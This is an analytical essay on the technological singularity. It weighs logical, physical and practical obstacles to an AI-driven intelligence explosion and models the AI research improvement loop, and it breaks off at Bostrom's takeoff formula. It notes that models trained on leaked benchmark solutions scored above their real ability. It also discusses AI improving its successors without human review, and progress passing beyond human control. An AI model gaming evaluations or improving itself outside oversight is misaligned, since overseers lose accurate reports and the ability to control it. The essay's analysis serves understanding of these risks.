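# Technical obstacles to a technological singularity: show-stoppers or engineering challenges?

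## What is meant by a singularity, and by an obstacle to one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-accelerating technical progress passes beyond human control or prediction. In most versions, progress accelerates because intelligent machines do research and design better machines, which then do better research, and so on. People disagree about whether technical obstacles would prevent a singularity or only make it slow and expensive. These obstacles include research that gets harder, limited computing power and data, and work that machines cannot yet do. Few people claim that a singularity is logically impossible.

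The word comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) opens with the well-known case of von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who in 1960 fitted the curve N(t) ∝ 1/(t* − t) to two thousand years of world population. This curve is a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the date t*. An exponential curve, by contrast, doubles at fixed intervals and stays finite at every date. The three put t* at Friday, 13 November 2026, but that day has passed and the world population is still finite. In astrophysics, as Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* explains, a singularity is a place where gravity is so strong that the equations for spacetime no longer make sense. The technological term took runaway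 growth from the first meaning and the failure of existing models from the second, but it does not require a literal infinity.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the mechanism its name. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly follow, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology. Good (1965) made the argument more precise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion,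 and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often omit.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build this machine in the twentieth century, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He was wrong about the date, but his prediction about the circuitry looks better, since today's strongest AI systems are neural networks.

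Good's argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers later recast in formal premises, is weakest where it claims that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. By Good's definition, the first machine can design a better one, but it doesn't follow that the second will make as large an improvement, or make it as soon. Most of the disputed obstacles are reasons why later improvements might be smaller or slower.

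Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) took the term from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of accelerating progress and an approaching singularity in human history. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. He saw four ways to reach it: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued that once such an intelligence drives progress, progress speeds up, including progress in making still more intelligent entities. He defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Relying largely on the steady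 improvement of computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, so the computers of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude (ten billion times) less powerful than a brain. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would have very powerful machines, but there would never be a singularity.

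The third classic version is *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He expected human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, based on extending exponential trends in computing that he grouped under a "law of accelerating returns". By then, he calculated, a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined. Kahn (2026) points out in *Welcome to the singularity* that Kurzweil added to Vinge's picture the idea that people would merge with the machines, through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. Because Kurzweil's date is for a transformation of human capability, his singularity could arrive late even if machines overtook people on time.

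### Three claims that share the name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted discussion of the singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

The first school is accelerating change, which is Kurzweil's. Technology helps produce more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form, the acceleration follows smooth curves, and a forecaster can use them to date future inventions with fair precision. The second is the event horizon, Vinge's school. Human brains have produced all progress so far, so a future shaped by greater intelligence will differ from the present in kind. In the strong form, predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart, so the future past that point is absolutely unpredictable. The third is the intelligence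 explosion, Good's school and Yudkowsky's own. Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong form, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical.

Yudkowsky noticed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's computing trends to 2099 contradicts both the event horizon, which rules out such forecasts, and the intelligence explosion, in which progress would outpace those trends.

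These distinctions help in interpreting the announcements of 2026, several of which Kahn collected. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they conceded that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have both said that it has arrived. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it began this year, by which he meant the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace people struggle to match. Stripe's evidence was that sign-ups of new businesses rose 50% in a year and incorporations through one of its products more than doubled. These figures are evidence of accelerating change, but they don't show that machines are improving machines at a rising rate.

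Musk repeated the claim on 22 November, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that there are still no cars that drive themselves in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in about 20 hours. The two were partly addressing different questions. A proof shows great ability in one field, while the lack of such cars suggests that AI is not yet capable in every field. An intelligence explosion depends more narrowly on AI's ability to do AI research.

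The dispute over technical obstacles is mainly about the intelligence explosion, and so is what follows. Even this term has several definitions. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it by its outcome: human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it by speed, as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI advances into months or less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter test for an explosion driven by software alone, requiring AI progress to accelerate even when neither computing power nor the number of human researchers grows. A scenario can meet the speed definition and still fail this test. If AI researchers replaced human ones and made progress ten times faster, but it then stayed at that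 speed, years of advances would fit into months without progress continuing to accelerate. Whether an explosion starts suddenly is a separate question. AISafety.info cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects it to start gradually.

### The improvement loop

Inside an AI company the loop runs as follows.

1. AI labour. The company runs many copies of its best model as researchers and programmers. This takes inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models.
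2. Research ideas. The copies propose changes to training methods, data and code.
3. Experiments. They try the ideas out, usually on models much smaller than the company's best. This takes experiment compute.
4. Better algorithms. The ideas that work add up to algorithmic progress, which means the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute.
5. A better model. The company trains a new model with the improved methods, which takes training compute, and sets it to work at step 1.

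All three kinds of compute can come from the same stock of chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers may have fewer chips left for their experiments.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two ways the new model adds labour. The model can do a larger share of the research tasks (capability), and it gets more research out of each unit of compute on the tasks that AI already does (efficiency). Greater efficiency works like population growth, and that growth could be fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, the compute of a single leading company could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. The estimate does not cover whether those workers would have enough experiments to run.

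The loop speeds up if each halving of the compute an AI researcher uses takes less than twice as much work as the previous one. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers need 12 months, or 12,000 researcher-months, to find methods that achieve the first halving. The company can then run 2,000 researchers on the same chips. If the next halving takes 18,000 researcher-months because the easy ideas have gone, it arrives in 9 months and the loop is accelerating. If it takes 24,000, it arrives in 12 months and the pace is unchanged. If it takes 30,000, it arrives in 15 months and the loop is slowing down. Chan and colleagues express this balance as r, the returns to research effort, and the loop accelerates when r is above 1. This simplified example assumes that the researchers never duplicate each other's work, wait for an experiment or need a human.

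Those omissions are the obstacles, and each affects a particular step of the loop. Tasks that AI cannot do hold up step 1. Ideas become harder to find at step 2, experiments need compute at step 3, and training a new model at step 5 takes data and time.

People use "recursive self-improvement" for the loop at any stage of automation, including when AI speeds up the work of human researchers. That broad sense already fits what AI companies report about themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, a stage the company says it has not reached.

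*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the software loop from two wider ones: a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chips. The main delay in the software loop is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. Bringing a new chip technology into factories and producing a large stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. The software loop alone might be too weak to drive an explosion while the wider loops are strong enough. LeCun's objection is strong here because the chip production loop needs machines that can mine, transport and build.

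### What an obstacle stops

A show-stopper is an obstacle that prevents a stated version of the singularity, however much effort people make in the stated time. An engineering challenge is an obstacle that people can remove or bypass with enough time, money or ingenuity. Which of the two an obstacle is depends on whether the claim is that a singularity will happen at all, within decades, within a few years, or without new hardware. For example, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by the year 2000. Whatever prevented one by then was a show-stopper for that prediction, but it did not rule out a later one.

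Obstacles can also be logical, physical, or practical. A logical obstacle would follow from what machines or minds are, and no amount of money could remove it. The physicist Roger Penrose's argument that human understanding is more than computation is of this type. Physical obstacles come from the laws of nature. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better chip technology could multiply effective compute about a millionfold before it reaches physical limits. Practical or economic obstacles are matters of cost, supply and waiting time, such as the years it takes to build a chip factory. An obstacle's type doesn't settle whether it is a show-stopper or an engineering challenge, though people tend to assume that logical obstacles are show-stoppers and practical ones are challenges. The table shows what each of four obstacles would do to an intelligence explosion if it were real.

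| Obstacle, if real | Ever | Within decades | Within a few years | Without new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical: no program can match human understanding | Stops it, if research needs that understanding | Same | Same | Same |
| Physical: chips can improve only about a millionfold | Limits how far it goes | Limits how far it goes | Little effect | No effect |
| Practical: new chip factories take years | Delays it | Delays it | Stops it, if it needs more chips than existing factories can make | No effect |
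| Practical: experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs | Delays it | Delays it | Stops it, unless the supply of chips grows fast enough | Stops it |

The obstacle in the last row is purely practical, yet it rules out one of the four versions of the claim. The physical limit in the second row doesn't rule out any of them.

Anyone who calls an obstacle a show-stopper should say which version of the claim, which deadline and which step of the loop it blocks, so that a single working bypass would refute them. Anyone who calls it an engineering challenge should name the bypass, its cost and roughly when it should work. Otherwise no evidence can count against them, because someone might always find a way later.

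Training time is an example. Training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every improvement needed a new run of that length, a company doing one run at a time could produce at most four generations of models a year, however brilliant its AI researchers were. That limit would rule out an intelligence explosion lasting a few weeks, but not one lasting several years. A company might get around the limit by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, which takes much less time. Researchers would need to measure how much of the gain from one generation to the next can come from such later improvements. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these can go.

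## Whether logic, mathematics or physics rules a singularity out

Anyone who wants to prove a singularity impossible needs a precise target. The clearest one is the argument that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, built out of Good's. By "AI" Chalmers means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

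1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than most believers in a singularity expect. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban and lack of interest. He avoids defining a defeater more broadly as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make his conclusion almost empty.

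### From AI to superintelligence

Chalmers gives two arguments that people will build AI. The first is that the brain, as far as biologists can tell, is a machine whose parts interact according to laws. If engineers learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, they will have AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. He admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat.

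The step to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer might not qualify either, since a more faithful copy is not more intelligent. Machine learning probably does, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Events since 2010 support this premise, since today's leading systems all come from machine learning, although "easily" is still open to dispute.

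Chalmers argues by mathematical induction that AI+ leads to superintelligence. The first machine more intelligent than its makers can design another that surpasses it by at least the same ratio, that machine can do the same, and enough repetitions produce superintelligence. The argument assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

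Even if every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, the total gain in intelligence depends on whether the improvements shrink from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and go on halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow.

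Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing designed the computer while the average person designed nothing important. The example is suggestive, but it gives no rate at which one improvement leads to the next. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions of this kind that lack adequate support.

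The argument does not need a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers restates it with any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers might build systems that program better still. An explosion in programming would then matter to the rest of the world to the extent that other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, rise with it. From this version he derives three classes of obstacle:

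- *Structural obstacles*: no ability amplifies itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be just short of the level needed to build something smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish as in the 21% example.
- *Correlation obstacles*: some ability does amplify itself, but the abilities that people care about don't rise with it.
- *Manifestation obstacles*: the ability to build better systems exists, but no one exercises it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

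Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity, but he thinks that if one doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that people, or the machines themselves, chose not to continue.

Shortages of energy and money are defeaters in the manifestation class. Chalmers's conclusion therefore already makes exceptions for many of the practical obstacles to a singularity. Someone who accepts every premise can still believe that a lack of chips will delay superintelligence for a century. Chalmers argues that superintelligence is possible and will come unless something prevents it. His argument includes no probability, and its only dates are the loose ones he stipulated. Separately, he personally estimated the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

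### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The best-known attempt to prove a singularity logically impossible concerns the premise that people will build AI at all. It relies on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. One of these, the system's Gödel sentence, amounts to the claim that the system cannot prove this very sentence. If the system is consistent, the sentence is true.

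The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can equal a human mind, because a machine that works by a formal system cannot prove that system's Gödel sentence, while a human mathematician can see that it is true. Roger Penrose later turned this into a proof by contradiction. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of the proof from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is the larger system F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove it. But F′ was supposed to cover everything I can know on this assumption, so the assumption is false and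 no formal system captures my reasoning.

The weak step is "I know that my reasoning is sound". Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians can show that *if* F is consistent then its Gödel sentence is true, but a machine can prove this too. To go further than the machine, a person would have to know that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. According to the Wikipedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky replied that people believe false things, so human mathematical understanding need not be consistent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig replied that nobody has proved that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to humans. People even seem to have Gödel-like sentences of their own, such as the philosopher C. H. Whiteley's "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except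 Lucas can assert without trouble.

Koellner points out that Gödel himself did not argue that his theorems show the mind cannot be mechanized. In *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, the logician Wrigley calls it a mistake to draw that conclusion from them.

Even if Penrose is right that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, those processes are still physical. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build machines that use them, since nothing in the idea of a singularity requires the machine to be an ordinary computer. Penrose's argument would at most rule out a singularity on present types of hardware, and then only if AI research needs the kind of insight that algorithms lack, such as recognizing the truth of one's own Gödel sentence. Improving a training method does not obviously require that kind of insight.

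### Consciousness and understanding

In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop combines the Gödel argument, which he admits critics have attacked extensively, with two others. He concludes that there is a "humanity gap", meaning that a human working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the same system alone, and that machines will therefore never make people redundant.

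Bishop also argues that computers cannot be conscious. Suppose a robot is conscious because it runs a certain program. Over a limited time and with a fixed input, the run is just a sequence of states. A rock also passes through a sequence of states, and someone could pair these one by one with the program's states. By that standard the rock runs the program too, so it must be conscious, along with everything else in the universe. Bishop finds this absurd. Critics have objected that, given a different input, a computer running the program would have responded correctly and the rock would not.

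The other argument is John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines himself in a room, following a program's instructions for manipulating Chinese characters so well that Chinese speakers outside take him for one of them. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so he concludes that carrying out a program is not enough for understanding.

Both arguments may be sound without affecting an intelligence explosion. Chalmers measures intelligence by what a system does, and in Searle's story the room gives perfect answers. A room that gave perfect answers about how to train neural networks would improve neural networks, whether or not anyone in it understood the subject. Bishop needs a further premise, that a system without consciousness or understanding must eventually fail at some task the research depends on. Mathematical insight is the only such task he argues for in detail. If November's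 proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, Claude has contributed to a famous piece of mathematics, which would weaken his case. Claude worked with a human, though, and Bishop expects that combination to remain strongest.

A permanent humanity gap would not rule out a singularity either. If human researchers always contributed a little but no longer had to approve each step, AI progress could still speed up enormously.

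### Complex systems

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe have argued for several years that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human, is mathematically impossible, which is a stronger claim than Bishop's. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argue that no mathematical model can describe how people behave in dialogue. Computer programs implement mathematical models, so on this argument no program can reproduce that behaviour, which AGI would have to do. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) allow that machines can partly emulate a mind, as a forecast partly emulates the weather.

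Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give the fullest recent version in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. Their central concept is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long stretch of one history equals the average over all possible histories, so a long enough record of the past is a good guide to the future. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss leaves a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they had, a decline of about 5% a round, so over many rounds almost every player's wealth shrinks towards zero.

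Machine learning fits a model to a sample of past data. The mathematical guarantee that the model will keep working applies only if future data come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human minds and their surroundings are complex systems that never settle into a fixed distribution, so no sample can represent them and the guarantee never applies.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical objections. The first rests on a proof that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. They reply, correctly, that the proof shows that a suitable network exists but not that training will find it, and that it covers only a fixed function. The second rests on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include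 a brain. They call the principle a conjecture and add that simulating a brain would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and do not claim that a brain is uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known. They argue that nobody can ever obtain the model this would require, which is a claim about what engineers can achieve, not a theorem. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the common reply that such a model may be unnecessary, since people built the internet and the world economy without being able to model either. A commenter answered that this misses Landgrebe and Smith's point, which is that representative training data is lacking, however well people understand the system.

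But the human brain already solves that problem. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that it responds adequately to non-ergodic situations without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. So a physical system can cope with an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of it, and evolution produced that system without a model of brains. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show why only organisms can do this. Their mathematics shows that a trained system isn't guaranteed to work on new kinds of data, but it may still work well enough, and how well it works has to be measured.

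Landgrebe and Smith distrust the existing measurements. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. An audit of 138 tasks that a strong model had often failed found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, along with signs that several models had been trained on solutions. Leaked solutions raise a model's score above its real ability, while tests that reject correct answers lower it. Landgrebe and Smith grant that none of this proves their thesis and that models achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to prevent leaks. They predict that machines will fail on tests that developers keep renewing with data unlike anything in training. Sustained success on such tests would count heavily against their thesis.

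Their thesis also concerns general intelligence, whereas an intelligence explosion needs machines that are good at AI research. Much of that research consists of programming and computer experiments, and they describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. If humans must always do the review, AI can't improve itself unattended, but that claim is narrower and easier to test than the claim that AGI is impossible.

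### Problems too hard for any computer

Computer scientists have proved that some problems are hard for every possible machine. Walsh argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that even exponential improvements in computers will not overcome them. Suppose that a planning problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer that can solve it for 50 parts in a day could solve it for only about 60 if it were a thousand times faster. Other problems are undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case correctly, however fast the hardware. One example is determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running.

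Walsh himself gives much of the reply. Most hardness results describe the worst case, and AI researchers mostly use heuristics, methods that usually give good answers to the cases that come up in practice. For example, finding the best possible settings for a neural network is intractable in the worst case, yet companies train enormous networks by accepting settings that are merely good. To improve AI, a machine only has to find a better training method than the current one, not the best possible one.

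Walsh adds that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem well. This is true, but the same limits apply to human researchers, who have made progress despite them. To prove that complexity is a show-stopper, someone would have to show that the particular problems on the way to better AI get harder faster than the machines improve. Computational complexity theory contains no such result. Walsh offers complexity as one of several reasons to think runaway growth improbable, and he does not claim that machines cannot surpass humans.

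### How far away the physical limits are

Chalmers quotes a version of the singularity, described by Yudkowsky in 1996, that would break the laws of physics if taken literally. In this version, computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are machines, they speed up along with the hardware, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers accepts that this cannot happen in a universe with finite energy. The important question is how far present machines are from the physical limits.

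One limit is the heat released by erasing information. By Landauer's principle, this is at least kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Current chips use far more energy. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 of its Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per chip, including the power used by the rest of the site. In training, a Rubin chip performs up to 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. This is 25 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. The margin for improvement is smaller than that, because an operation erases several bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten for an operation on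 8-bit numbers. At Rubin's 8-bit speed, that leaves room for about a 5-millionfold improvement in energy efficiency.

Silicon chips of the present type will stop improving long before they get there. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated where (CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips). They added up the two main costs of an operation. Switching transistors is the first, and here a reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum and an operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. The other cost is charging the wires between transistors, which depends on the length of the wires and on the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues drew values for all these quantities at random from plausible ranges and obtained a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with an uncertainty of about a factor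 of five either way. (They give Landauer's minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip is small beside that uncertainty.)

Their ceiling is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. On the figures above, it is still about 340 times the efficiency of Rubin. The two multiples are not strictly comparable, since Ho and colleagues counted only the chip's own power and converted from 16-bit operations. Either way, conventional silicon has room for about eight more doublings in efficiency. Once efficiency stops rising, the price of electricity also sets a minimum cost for computing, however cheap the chips become. In 2023 computing cost far more than that minimum, since an H100 cost about $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000.

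Going further would take different hardware. Landauer's principle applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so nobody can tell from the 0 which pair went in. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the only way around the limit is to compute reversibly, so that the inputs can always be recovered from the outputs, on circuits that avoid wasting their stored energy as heat. Ho and colleagues left such circuits out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to use them.

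A more remote limit applies even to reversible machines. Margolus and Levitin proved that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd uses this theorem in *Computational capacity of the universe* to count the operations available to the whole universe, and in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* to find the limit for a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If all its mass were available as energy, the laptop could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits, at a temperature of a billion degrees. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives bounds that are three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lower for a machine that does many operations at once and nine lower for one that does them in sequence. Even the tightest of these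 bounds is more than 20 orders of magnitude above the speed of a Rubin chip.

Forethought has combined estimates like these to work out how far effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better methods, could grow. It estimates room for about 12 orders of magnitude of improvement in software, six in chip technology up to Landauer's limit, and five from producing more chips with the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add nine more.

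Forethought calls this a rough note, and the software figure is the least certain of the three. It starts with the gap of five orders of magnitude between the computation in a human lifetime of learning (10²⁴ operations) and that used to train a then-hypothetical GPT-6 (10²⁹). It then adds four to ten orders of magnitude because better data and algorithms could improve on the brain. The total changes if the brain's operations are more or less useful than a computer's.

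A distant physical limit would prevent infinite growth, but nearly everything that people hope or fear from an intelligence explosion could happen before growth ends. In the accelerating case of the previous section's improvement loop, the AI company needed 12 months for its first halving of the compute per AI researcher and 9 months for the next. If each further halving takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 48 months. If physics stops the process after 20 halvings, a gain of about a million times, the company reaches that limit less than a week before the 48 months are up. If the limit is only seven halvings, a gain of 128 times, the company reaches it after about 42 months.

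Progress would probably slow well before it reached physical limits, as Forethought also expects, because the last improvements are likely to be the hardest. How soon it starts to slow depends on the returns to research, which the laws of physics don't determine.

### From possible to likely

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord attack the belief in a singularity without trying to show that one is impossible. They looked for rational arguments and empirical evidence for it, found neither, and concluded that believers are fideists, people who rest a weighty belief on faith. Their claim that there are no rational arguments seems too strong, because Chalmers's premises are at least a rational argument. But the Bringsjords had a point, since a conditional argument with an unmeasured growth assumption is thin support for a confident forecast. Their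 verdict was also about the evidence of 2011, and new evidence could overturn it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Walsh quotes, made a similar complaint in 2008. He wrote that a future is not likely just because people can picture it, and gave domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars as examples. A domed city would break no law of nature, and these things failed to arrive for ordinary reasons such as cost, danger and a lack of demand.

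Forecasting a singularity also means multiplying the probabilities of several steps. If each of Chalmers's three premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, and there is an 80% chance that no defeater intervenes, the probability that all four conditions hold is only 41%. These numbers are invented, and Chalmers offers none for the steps after human-level AI. Someone can also find one premise likely and a later one unlikely. Walsh, for example, expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years of writing, but thought runaway growth would probably not follow.

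## The view that the obstacles are engineering challenges

The Bringsjords and Pinker wanted a reason to think that a possible future is also likely. People who regard the obstacles as engineering challenges usually answer that inventors have run into limits before and found another technology when one could go no further. Kurzweil generalized this pattern into a law.

### The law of accelerating returns

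Kurzweil set out the law of accelerating returns in a 2001 essay and again in *The Singularity Is Near*. According to the law, a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off near its limits, so its performance follows an S-curve. As it levels off, the rewards for replacing it grow, more people and money go into finding a successor, and the best tools of the old generation help build the new one. The successor begins its own S-curve from a higher level. These S-curves, joined end to end, form an exponential curve, although no single technology grows exponentially for long.

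Kurzweil's main example was the amount of computing that $1,000 buys. It rose through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. He expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next. On his view, the ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated for conventional silicon, about eight doublings above today's chips, is the top of one S-curve, and growth would continue with the next technology.

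The pattern held in computing for a century, but nothing in the law guarantees that a successor will be ready in time, or at all. Airliners got faster for decades, first with propellers and then with jets, but have cruised at roughly 900 kilometres an hour since about 1960. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, but it retired in 2003 and no airline has replaced it. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, raised a similar objection to Kurzweil's argument in 2011.

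### Several routes to the same place

If one technology can replace another, perhaps one route to superhuman intelligence can too. Vinge had listed four routes, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that because there are several, a blockage on one need not keep people from succeeding by another. Besides AI, the main candidates are whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in fine detail and run it as a program, and the biological enhancement of people.

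If each of these three routes had a 50% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail only one time in eight. But they aren't fully independent, since a shortage of computing power would hold up both AI and brain emulation. Brain emulation and embryo selection are also far behind AI. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could add 11 or 12 IQ points, given good enough genetic predictions, but the children would need two decades to become researchers. The argument therefore mainly supports the claim that a singularity will happen eventually, and gives almost no support to a singularity by 2030, which depends on AI alone.

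### Bostrom's formula for speed

Bostrom also gave this view its standard way of discussing how fast a takeoff would be:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of such effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Suppose that machines do all the work, so that optimization power is proportional to their intelligence, I. There are then three simple cases, with c a constant:

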